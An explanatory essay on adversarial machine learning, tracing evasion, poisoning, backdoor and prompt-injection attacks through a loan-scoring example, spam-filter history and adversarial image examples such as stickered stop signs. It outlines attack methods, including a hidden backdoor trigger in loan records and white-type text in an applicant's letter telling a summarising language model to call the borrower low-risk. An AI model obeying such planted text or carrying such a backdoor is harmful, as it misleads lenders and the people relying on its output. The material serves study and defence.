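# Security neglected in the early design of AI algorithms, and how attackers turn it into wrong decisions

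## How do learning systems reach decisions, and where can an attacker interfere?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To sort loan applications without it, a programmer might write a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed a certain share of income. A learning algorithm instead uses past cases to set the internal numbers of a model, which turns an input into an output such as a label, a score or a piece of text. Lenders, email providers and antivirus companies all run such models, and some of the people whose data the models process would profit from a wrong answer. The field of adversarial machine learning studies what those people can do and how to stop them.

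People disagree about why attacks on learning systems work. Some blame the designers of the early algorithms for assuming that data would be honest. Others think the weakness is inherent in learning from data, and that no foresight would have removed it.

### A loan-screening model, from records to decision

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses 396,030 loan records from the large public archive of Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with individual lenders online. Each record describes a borrower and a loan in fields such as annual income, debt-to-income ratio, interest rate and loan purpose. It also gives the loan's outcome, which is the label the model has to predict. The label is either "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off" (the lender has written the debt off). Loans with any other status are excluded because their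 final result is unknown, as *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) explains. Applicants who were refused a loan have no outcome, so the model learns nothing from them.

The researchers removed fields that a lender would not have when deciding, filled in some missing values, and rescaled the numbers to between 0 and 1. They trained on 80% of the records and tested on the other 20%.

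Their simplest model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each field by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of repayment. Training repeatedly compares these probabilities with what the borrowers did and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A neural network stacks several layers of such sums, which lets it learn more complicated patterns but makes its decisions much harder to explain from the weights.

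The logistic regression was right 82.6% of the time on untampered records. It caught about 76% of the defaults, but only 54% of the loans it flagged did default.

In use, an applicant fills in a form, the model returns a score, and the lender compares the score with a cut-off or uses it to set an interest rate. A misjudgement is a wrong model output caused by manipulation. It becomes a wrong decision only if it pushes the score across the cut-off and nobody catches it. A loan officer may well miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

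### Three design habits

**Minimising average error.** Write x for the fields of one past application, y for what happened to the loan, and θ for the model's weights. A loss function L assigns each prediction a penalty, which is small when the model gave high odds to what happened and large when it gave low odds. Over n past loans, the average error is

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(x₁, y₁; θ) + L(x₂, y₂; θ) + … + L(xₙ, yₙ; θ)]

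and training looks for the θ that makes R(θ) as small as possible. *POTs* (2018), a paper on how people might push back against automated systems, gives a bank's credit-scoring objective in this form, apart from the division by n, which makes no difference to the best θ.

A low R(θ) is good news about the typical applicant. It sets no limit on the error for an application that an opponent has chosen. An application unlike anything in the records appears in none of the n terms, so training puts little pressure on the model to get it right. Suppose one honest application in 10,000 falls in some odd corner of the data, say a very high income combined with very high card debt and a loan for a wedding. A model that is wrong about every application in that corner adds at most 0.01 percentage points to its overall error rate, which no lender would notice. An applicant who can steer an application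 into the corner, however, faces a model that is wrong every time. What matters to that applicant is

max L(x′, y; θ), taken over every x′ that the applicant could submit in place of x

and this maximum can be as large as the loss function allows while the average stays tiny. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, call attacks from such thinly populated regions "blind-spot" evasion. Training can assign the region to either class without any substantial rise in the training loss.

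Some lies work even if the model has no blind spot. If an applicant who is a bad risk submits the same figures as one who is a good risk, their records are identical, and Biggio and Roli point out that no learning algorithm could tell them apart. Only checking the figures themselves would help.

**Making the same-distribution assumption.** The data a system receives in use are assumed to come from the same source, with the same statistics, as the training data. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call a version of this assumption the "fundamental underlying hypothesis" of machine-learning systems. It lets a lender treat a model's error on past loans as a forecast of its error on next year's. Testing on the 20% of records held back from training does not protect against a failure of this assumption, because those records come from the same archive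 as the training data.

An adversary breaks the assumption by reacting to the model. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who discover that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to several smaller ones. In lending, the break can be harder to see. Some past borrowers presumably overstated their incomes too, so the model has learned how stated incomes, including exaggerated ones, relate to repayment. Its forecasts go wrong when applicants change how they exaggerate in response to the model.

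**Accepting data from unchecked sources.** Applicants report much of the information in a loan application themselves. The Lending Club records include a field for verification status, but the training procedure treats it as just another column, so a doubtful record gets the same weight in the average as a sound one.

The habit of trusting unverified data is harder to give up at larger scale. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that text-generating models perform better when trained on larger datasets. Developers therefore scrape text from a wide range of sources, including many that strangers can contribute to. Nobody can verify trillions of words of web text the way a bank can verify an applicant's income by asking for payslips.

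### Where the attacker gets in

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. A dishonest borrower wants one approval, knows what past refusals and lenders' websites reveal, and can change their own form and documents. A contractor who trains the model for the lender knows and can change far more. The table applies the attack classes from Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy to the loan system.

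| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input so that a finished model gives the wrong output | The application form, after training | Some fields of one application |
| Poisoning: altering training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants | The loan records, before training or retraining | A share of the records, sometimes their outcomes too |
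| Backdoor: planting a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger | The records, the training code or the model itself, and later an application | One of those entry points, plus an application that carries the trigger |
| Prompt injection: placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that it follows them in place of its user's or developer's | Letters or web pages that a language model processes for the lender | One document that the model will read |

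In evasion attacks, the limits on what an attacker can change matter as much as the mathematics. A borrower can inflate their income, for example, but can't alter a bankruptcy register. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) counts a change only if it is feasible in the domain. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their simulated attackers change only details an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, debt ratio and card balances, and only by up to a tenth of each number's range.

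ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). The attack lowered the logistic regression's ROC AUC from 0.904 to 0.862 and cut the number of defaults it predicted from about 17,232 to 15,947, or roughly 7%. In a tuning run without the restriction on fields, attacks of the same strength lowered ROC AUC to 0.78 or less. The simulated attackers knew the model's weights and faced no payslip checks, so an ordinary borrower would probably achieve less.

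Lenders retrain their models as new loans are repaid or default, which makes poisoning possible. *POTs* simulated this with a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications. A logistic regression trained on 800 of them classified 75.5% of the other 200 correctly. The simulated poisoning was meant to help applicants with little money in the bank whom the model had wrongly refused. In the scenario, volunteers take out and repay loans that an algorithm has picked for them, using personal details similar to those of the people they want to help.

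Ten such loans, equal to 1.25% of the training set, cut wrongful refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when other customers' loans arrived in the same period. They also increased the number of loans wrongly granted, sharply from the seventh loan onwards. The experiment was small, and the volunteers had the bank's own training data, which real outsiders would have to approximate. But all ten records would have been true, and they would have passed a check on their origin. Borrowers also control their own labels by deciding whether to repay, and few other kinds of training data give outsiders that much control.

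A backdoor requires more of the attacker. Imagine that the contractor adds records in which loans of exactly $7,777 for moving house are always repaid in full, and trains a neural network on them. Ordinary applications get much the same scores as before, so testing on the held-back records doesn't expose the backdoor. Months later an accomplice applies for a $7,777 loan for moving house, and the network predicts full repayment. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use, although an attacker with access to the source code can also plant a backdoor there.

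Prompt injection requires a model that can follow instructions, which a logistic regression cannot do. Suppose the lender adds a language model that summarises applicants' supporting letters for the loan officer. The model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's letter as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands typed into a data field. An applicant could attack the lender's model without access to its training data or weights, by adding a line in white type to the letter that tells the model to describe the borrower as low-risk.

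### Huawei's two diagnoses

Huawei's *AI Security White Paper*, published in October 2018, attributes such weaknesses in its second chapter to a "lack of security consideration at the early development of AI algorithms". It argues that this lets attackers manipulate a model's results in ways that lead to misjudgement.

The executive summary of the same document gives another root cause, a "lack of explainability", meaning that nobody can fully say why a model gave the answer it did. A short digest of Huawei's *AI Security White Paper* (2018), which also advertises a Huawei conference that October, mentions only explainability. So Huawei seems to have put less weight on the neglect of security in early design.

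Designers may have both ignored attackers and built models that nobody can interpret, but a lender would address the two problems differently. If neglect is the cause, the lender would do the work that the designers skipped, which some researchers had been urging since 2004. It would write a threat model, attack its own system before launch, verify incomes and trace where its records come from, none of which requires understanding the model's weights. If opacity is the cause, the lender would need a different model, or at least tools that estimate which inputs drove a given score. Huawei argues that nobody can effectively design a secure model whose working principle is unknown.

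The loan experiments provide some evidence against the idea that a lack of explainability is the root cause of evasion. Logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, lost about 0.04 of ROC AUC under the main attacks, while the neural network that Niewzwaag and colleagues tested beside it lost about 0.03. Such a small gap on one dataset does not show that transparent models are weaker, but they are clearly not immune. The ten-loan poisoning also worked on a logistic regression. Readable weights may even help a dishonest applicant by showing which field to inflate.

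The case for explainability is stronger with backdoors because a neural network consists of parameters, with no source code to inspect, so a planted behaviour is hard to find, as Huawei says. For lending, though, the white paper's stated reason for explanations is that a lender who cannot justify a refusal may be accused of discrimination, which is a separate problem from manipulation.

The white paper's defence plan also fits better with neglected security as the cause of the weakness than with a lack of explainability. The plan has three layers: countermeasures to known attacks, stronger models, and a secure architecture around them. Explainability is one item in the middle layer. Most of the other measures, such as filtering training data, separating the model from the final decision and handing uncertain cases to a person, would work on a model that nobody can explain.

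Vassilev and colleagues suggest a third cause, the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems. If they are right, earlier attention to security would have reduced the opportunities for attack but not eliminated them. In the loan example, a payslip check catches a false income whichever model the lender uses, but replacing the neural network with a logistic regression does not. Neither step would have stopped the volunteers with their ten honest loans.

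## Was security really overlooked when these algorithms were designed?

Security was only partly overlooked. Theorists were studying malicious training data by 1985, and by 2004 researchers had published working attacks on spam filters. But the early theory did not cover attacks on finished models, and for years the later warnings had little effect on how most people built and tested learning systems.

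### Malicious errors in learning theory

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a mathematical definition of learning from examples, now called the probably approximately correct (PAC) model. Under this definition, an algorithm learns if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error rate is below a chosen level. In the original model, no one tampers with the examples. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) points out that Valiant introduced malicious examples a year later, by letting an adversary supply a fixed share of the training data. He found algorithms that could cope with a small share, but suspected that learning might be "only feasible with very low error rates". According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), later work confirmed his suspicion.

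The main proof came from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which they first presented in the late 1980s. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm's internal state. They showed that, for almost any class of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once the malicious share of the examples reaches

ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 10% (90% accuracy), the attacker's share of the data must stay below 0.10 / 1.10, or about 9.1%. For a target error of 1%, it must stay below about 0.99%.

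A simplified argument, close to the one in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 1,000 honest training emails include 100 copies of one newsletter, and the algorithm has to learn whether the user considers it spam. If the user does, all 100 honest copies are labeled "spam", and the adversary adds 100 more labeled "legitimate". If the user doesn't, the labels are reversed. In both cases the algorithm receives 1,100 emails in which the newsletter's labels split evenly, so it can't infer the user's view from the data. Whichever answer it chooses, it will misclassify 10% of honest mail in one of the two cases. The adversary needs 100 of the 1,100 emails, or 9.1%, to cause this. Collecting more mail doesn't help if the adversary's share stays the same.

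An algorithm that can answer at random does better. If it tosses a coin for each newsletter, it gets half of them wrong, or 5% of honest mail, whatever the user thinks of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* proves that, with enough data, algorithms can get arbitrarily close to this halved error for any class of rules of limited complexity. An earlier proof showed that the error cannot be reduced further.

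Kearns and Li contrasted these limits with the case of accidental errors. If labels flip at random, algorithms can learn some kinds of rule even when nearly half the labels are wrong. A system that tolerates random errors may therefore still be vulnerable to sabotage, and theorists knew this more than a decade before the first attacks on spam filters.

They also found that one design choice, learning from only one kind of example, makes matters much worse. When the rule to be learned requires a particular combination of yes-or-no features, an algorithm that sees only examples satisfying the rule can tolerate a malicious share of less than ε / (n − 1), where ε is the target error and n is the number of features. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is 0.1%.

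Given a large enough sample, a rule that makes close to the fewest possible mistakes on the training data will still meet the target as long as the malicious share is below ε/4, or 2.5% in the newsletter example. Finding such a rule may take impractically long, however. The result partly justifies the habit of minimising average error, which is about the best an algorithm with fixed answers can do against an adversary who corrupts training data to raise the overall error rate.

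Kearns and Li's theory did not cover evasion. They measured success on honest data from the same source as the honest training examples, and reasoned that an algorithm could safely ignore very rare examples. That is unsafe against evasion, because an attacker can choose rare inputs that the algorithm never learned to handle.

They also did not have real attackers in mind. Their examples of bad data were an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable communication equipment, and they used an adversary to account for the worst that such faults could do. "Known but unsolved" therefore fits poisoning in the 1980s, although part of the problem has no solution. Evasion was almost unknown in this branch of theory.

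### Spam filters and their opponents

Spammers had an obvious reason to look for ways to evade filters. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described a filter that uses past mail to estimate how strongly each word suggests spam, then combines the estimates. He reported that it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000. He thought spammers could not get around software that recognised their messages, because they had to deliver the message somehow.

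Spammers tried to beat the filters anyway. In January 2003, Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote a filter called POPFile, gave a talk that listed eleven of their tricks, including emails with a picture and no words. That August, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) examined spam designed to beat filters like his and concluded that the tricks weren't working. His own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

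His optimism seems to have been common. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that most people in the field had expected learning filters to fight spam for them, before the work turned into a cat-and-mouse game. This is one developer's memory, but it matches what Graham was writing at the time.

In January 2004 Graham-Cumming demonstrated a more serious attack at a spam conference at MIT. According to a BBC account quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually found the words that worked best. He needed only the first filter's decisions, not access to its internal numbers.

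Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, judged the attack too laborious for reaching a single user but thought it might be worthwhile against a large group that shared one filter. They then tried a less laborious attack, adding words from a list of common English words to a very short spam message. They made 1,000 versions at each length and tested them on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, after training the filters on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate emails.

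With 50 added words, SpamBayes labelled only 16 of the 1,000 versions as spam and was unsure about the rest. With 100 words it passed 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed all of them. After the original spam message was added to its training data, SpamBayes passed 735 versions with 100 added words, but still passed all of them with 200. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version. A test of two filters on one message can't show how common the weakness was, and Wittel and Wu asked for larger tests.

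Wittel and Wu explain that SpamBayes was working as its designers intended. An email with many innocent words and few suspicious ones is usually legitimate, and the filter went wrong because someone had chosen the words to get past it. Filter developers clearly knew about evasion by this point, but Wittel and Wu found that most of them dealt with each trick after it appeared, and that few people had studied attacks in their own right.

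### Putting the attacker into the model

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, were among the first to address the neglect of security in these algorithms. They observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume that the data do not depend on what the data miner does. Researchers in fraud and intrusion detection had already noticed that opponents adapt, but Dalvi and colleagues knew of no systematic way to account for this. Algorithms that track gradual changes in the data weren't enough, because they don't account for changes opponents make in response to the classifier.

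Their solution treats filtering as a game with costs on both sides. The filter in the game, a naive Bayes classifier, gives each word a score that reflects how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the scores. A spammer whose message is over the threshold looks for the changes that

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ distance above the threshold

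Suppose a message is 3 points over the spam threshold. Adding an innocent word might remove 1 point and lower the message's value to the spammer by 1, because it slightly dilutes the sales pitch. Misspelling the product's name removes 3 points but lowers the value by 5. The spammer therefore adds three innocent words, if getting the message through is worth more than 3. The improved filter is designed on the assumption that the spammer has made this calculation, and it classifies messages accordingly. In tests on spam, it greatly outperformed an ordinary naive Bayes filter.

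The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then changes one feature at a time to turn the first into the second. When the filter's decision changes, the attacker has found a feature that matters. The attacker then works with messages near that boundary and measures how much each other feature must change to reverse the decision again, which reveals its relative weight.

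For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the loan-screening logistic regression does, this takes a manageable number of queries. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as desired to the successful disguise that requires the least change. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, even finding out whether one matters can be computationally intractable, but the attacker can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. So keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection if outsiders can test it freely. The proofs assume that the attacker knows the features and can create any combination of them, which a spammer may not be able to do.

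Lowd and Meek conceded that solving spammers' problems might look counterproductive, but argued that designers had to learn about weaknesses before they could fix them. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues then widened the question from spam to learning systems in general. They classified attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their running example.

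| Axis | Options | Example with an intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative or exploratory | Corrupting the training traffic, or probing the detector without changing its training |
| Specificity | Targeted or indiscriminate | Getting one chosen exploit through, or any exploit at all |
| Security violation | Integrity or availability | Intrusions pass as normal, or errors become so frequent that administrators switch the detector off |

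Causative attacks correspond to poisoning. Exploratory attacks include evasion and the probing that prepares for it. The availability category covers attempts to make people abandon a model, which may benefit an attacker more than fooling it once. This danger is easy to miss in accuracy figures.

Barreno and colleagues also calculated the cost of one poisoning attack. Their simplified detector treats everything within a fixed distance of average past traffic as normal, and retrains only on traffic that it has accepted. This sounds cautious, but an attacker can keep placing traffic just inside the boundary and drag the average along. If the detector starts with N honest data points and the attacker supplies everything after that, moving the centre by D times the detector's radius takes at least

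N × (e^D − 1)

attack points, where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 honest points, a move of one radius takes about 1,718 attack points and a move of two radii about 6,389. The effort grows quickly with distance, so a large stock of honest data does buy some protection.

In their review of earlier research, they named Kearns and Li's paper as the earliest theoretical work they knew of on learning in the presence of an adversary. So security researchers had found this work by 2006, well over a decade after its publication.

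### The second discovery

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and mention even earlier work in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. They say the primary misconception about the field is that it began in 2014, the date many later papers give, when researchers reported that barely visible changes to images could fool deep neural networks. A major machine-learning conference hosted a workshop on adversarial environments in 2007. Before 2010, researchers were already trying a simple defence for spam filters, spreading the weights more evenly so that a spammer had to change more words.

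Even specialists misjudged how secure some models were. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the model was robust because it was nonlinear, meaning that it did more than add up weighted features. Biggio, Roli and others doubted this and designed an attack on nonlinear models that used the gradient, a calculation that shows which changes to an input alter the model's score fastest. The attack worked, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same approach to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable, which meant that their earlier attack had failed mostly because it was weak.

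The researchers who studied deep networks, by contrast, wanted to see what the networks had learned. They expected that changing a network's answer would require an obvious change to the picture. According to Biggio and Roli, the work that followed independently rediscovered much of what the older field already knew. Attacks that used a substitute model in place of the target defeated one proposed defence, distillation. Biggio and his co-authors had already published the idea of using a substitute, so some of the effort that went into that defence was probably avoidable.

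### Why the warnings changed little

From 2004 on, evasion was known, at least to researchers who worked on spam and intrusion detection. Most other people who trained models seem to have paid it little attention, and some of their reasons were sensible.

One reason security was neglected was the way researchers measured progress. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, complained that data-mining researchers generally treated spam as a static text-classification problem, and noted that realistic datasets were hard to obtain and share. Privacy was part of the difficulty, since few people will publish their legitimate email. A fixed archive is convenient for comparing algorithms, but the spammers in it can't react to the filter. Biggio and Roli illustrate the result with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on untampered data, while the other loses accuracy more slowly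 as attacks get stronger. The first would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, even if the second would make fewer mistakes in actual use.

Many of the methods were also first developed for settings where attacks were less likely. Spam filters grew out of research on sorting text, and a journalist, for example, has no reason to disguise a sports report as business news. Graham-Cumming's 2003 talk listed POPFile's popularity as a spam filter under the heading "The Unexpected". If he hadn't foreseen that use, he could hardly have designed POPFile to resist spammers.

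The warnings were also scattered across fields whose researchers read different work. Kearns and Li wrote for theorists, Dalvi and colleagues for data miners, and Barreno and colleagues for a computer-security conference. A developer who followed only one of these fields could easily miss the warnings in the other two, and the rediscoveries after 2014 suggest that many capable researchers did.

Even people who heard the warnings had reason to give them low priority. Wittel and Wu found that most spammers relied on crude tricks, such as splitting up words, and predicted that they would adopt stronger attacks only if the gain justified the effort. Four years later, in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) passed on news of a poisoning attack that could make the filter useless if the attacker controlled just 1% of its training messages. The attack filled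 spam with huge numbers of dictionary words, so that a filter trained on it would start to block legitimate mail. Mason said that it closely resembled work from 2004, and that he hadn't seen spammers using such attacks. A filter developer with limited time would reasonably focus on the spam that was actually arriving.

Developers who did want to act had few proven defences. Dalvi and colleagues' filter needed estimates of the spammer's costs. Barreno and colleagues described their defences as speculative, and warned that one of them, adding randomness to the model's decision boundary, would also increase errors on honest data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on attacking a widely used type of classifier, cited several learning methods from 2006 to 2010 that allowed for certain kinds of corrupted data, but none offered general protection. The fairest description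 of the decade from 2004 to 2014 is that specialists knew about the problem but had not solved it. The charge of ignoring it fits developers who had read about the attacks, put models where people had a motive to cheat, and still tested them only on honest data.

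## Why can a small change to an input flip a model's answer?

Most models combine many inputs into a score, and an attacker can change each input slightly in whichever direction moves the score most towards the wrong answer. Each change is tiny, but together they can change the score a lot. Wittel and Wu's padded spam worked this way, with each innocent word moving SpamBayes's score a little closer to "legitimate". A picture gives an attacker many more inputs to change, because every pixel is an input. An input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model misjudges it is called an adversarial example.

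### A thousand small pushes

A linear model might have 1,000 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel in a picture. The model multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It puts the picture in one class if the total is above zero and in the other if it is below.

Suppose an honest picture scores +0.6, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 off the score, so together they take off

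1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score falls from +0.6 to −0.4, so the picture changes class. The attacker changed each input by 0.1, but anything over 0.06 would have been enough.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.1. Roughly half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical shift (the standard deviation) is

√1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

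Random changes would cancel a score of +0.6 only if they shifted it by about 19 times the typical amount, which in practice never happens. A designer who tests this model with random noise will conclude that it is very stable.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that with n inputs, an average weight of size m and a maximum change of ε per input, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n. Random changes produce a shift that grows only with √n, so an attacker can cause a shift about √n times larger than chance would. That is about 32 times larger for 1,000 inputs and 388 times larger for the 150,528 inputs of a colour picture 224 pixels square. A loan application has far fewer inputs, and a borrower can change only some of them. This fits the loan experiments, where attacks on a few plausible fields did much less damage than attacks of the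 same strength on all of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range. The model misclassified 99% of the altered digits, compared with 1.6% of ordinary ones. The change is easy to see, but people could still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

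### From linear models to deep networks

There was no obvious reason to expect deep networks, with their many layers, to behave like this. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested them by choosing a wrong label for each picture x and looking for the change r that would

minimise the size of r, subject to: the network gives x + r the wrong label, and every pixel stays within its normal range

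The smallest change that flips a model's answer is usually too hard to find exactly, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used an approximate method. It succeeded on every picture tested, in every network studied. In one demonstration, the well-known network AlexNet labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although the average change was only about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

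In one comparison, random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong left none.

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y; θ))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient, which has one slope per pixel. Each slope shows whether brightening that pixel would increase or decrease the model's error. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. Training already computes gradients to adjust the weights, so the same software can produce the attack with almost no extra work.

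This step gives exactly the worst possible change for a linear model and only approximates it for a deep network, but the approximation is good enough to cause many errors. With the same visible changes as before (ε = 0.25), one type of network misclassified 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. Because the networks were so confident, a system that sends only doubtful cases to a person would have let most of these errors through.

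### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute a gradient, but can use a different model from the target. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning a picture designed to fool one model also fools another.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how often pictures altered to fool one model also fool another. With two small networks of different sizes, pictures designed for the larger one fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those designed for the smaller one fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise stronger than these alterations caused no errors in either network. Across all their models, the transfer rate ranged from 2% to 87.1% and was highest between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. Some pictures also fooled networks trained on separate data.

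An attacker can therefore train a substitute model for the same task, design altered pictures that fool it, and submit them to the real target. Most of the pictures may fail against the target if the two models are very different. This could be a serious obstacle for an attacker with only one attempt, but it matters little to one who can try a thousand pictures.

### The stop sign

Altering a digital file is easier than altering an object in front of a camera. The camera's distance and angle vary, it may not pick up very small changes, and printers can't reproduce every colour. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) presents an attack on road signs designed to work despite these problems.

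They started from photographs of a stop sign under different conditions, and added variety by cropping and by changing the brightness. Their algorithm then looked for one pattern that would

minimise: size of the pattern + penalty for unprintable colours + average loss for the label "Speed Limit 45" across all the views

The last term is small when the model confidently reads the sign as "Speed Limit 45". The researchers confined the pattern to areas that resembled graffiti or abstract art, since drivers are used to seeing vandalised signs, then printed it and stuck it on a real sign.

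They built two classifiers to attack. One learned 17 common American signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. The other learned German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones, and was 95.7% accurate. In the stationary tests, they photographed the signs from 5 to 40 feet away, using 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away and classified every tenth frame.

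| Change to the stop sign | Target model | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | American signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract-art stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack succeeded if the model gave the speed limit the attackers had chosen, which was 80 for the German-sign model. Both models recognised the unaltered signs in the comparison tests. With the abstract-art stickers, the American-sign model often had low confidence in its answer, and its confidence in the false speed limit was below 50% in four of the 15 stationary photographs. The German-sign model had much higher confidence in most of its errors.

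These figures don't mean that stickers could have made a car run a stop sign in 2017. The researchers attacked classifiers they had built, with complete access to the weights. They drove at no more than 20 mph on a straight track and cropped each picture by hand so that the classifier received little besides the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the abstract-art attack made one model output the chosen speed limit about 70% of the time and the other about 60%, though the models gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

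The hand-cropping matters because a car first needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. One response states its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). However, Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their attack fooled a detector called YOLO. With one sticker, they also made a standard image classifier, which they had not trained, mistake a microwave for a phone in nine of ten photographs.

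An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the road sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the camera, so the attacker would not have to alter every object the model might see. The same arithmetic also applies to medical scans and to the files that commercial security products check.

### Competing explanations

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never finds. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), later work undermined this idea by showing that adversarial examples form dense regions instead of isolated points.

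**Near-linear behaviour.** Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers had deliberately chosen near-linear components because they are easier to train. One popular component, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, in which an attack on one model also works on another. If different models approximate the same best linear classifier, changes in the same directions will fool them.

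*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly by examining networks along the straight line from an ordinary picture to its altered version. If the explanation were exactly right, both pictures would lie in one region where the network is linear. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the attack direction than in random directions. The one-step attack still works, presumably because the initial slopes point in roughly the right direction even though they change along the way. Near-linearity therefore seems to be a useful approximation but only part of the cause.

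A small change can flip a model's answer because the model was trained on too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that resisting small changes can require many more training examples than ordinary accuracy does. Their simplest case has two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), ordinary accuracy in this case needs a constant number of examples, however many input values each example has, while equal accuracy under attack needs a number that grows with √d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 input values, √d is about 55.

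In the linear model, every weight contains some chance error when training data are scarce. On an ordinary input, these errors raise the score about as often as they lower it, so they largely cancel out. An attacker matches each change to its weight, including the error, so the errors add up instead. More data shrink the errors. Schmidt and colleagues' proof holds for any training algorithm and any type of model, so in this setting a better algorithm could not have removed the need for extra data. The size of the gap depends on the data, and real photographs are more complex than the two simple clouds in the proof. However, the researchers found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets.

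In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the data contain patterns that people do not perceive, which predict the right label but which a small change to the input can reverse. They call these patterns "non-robust features".

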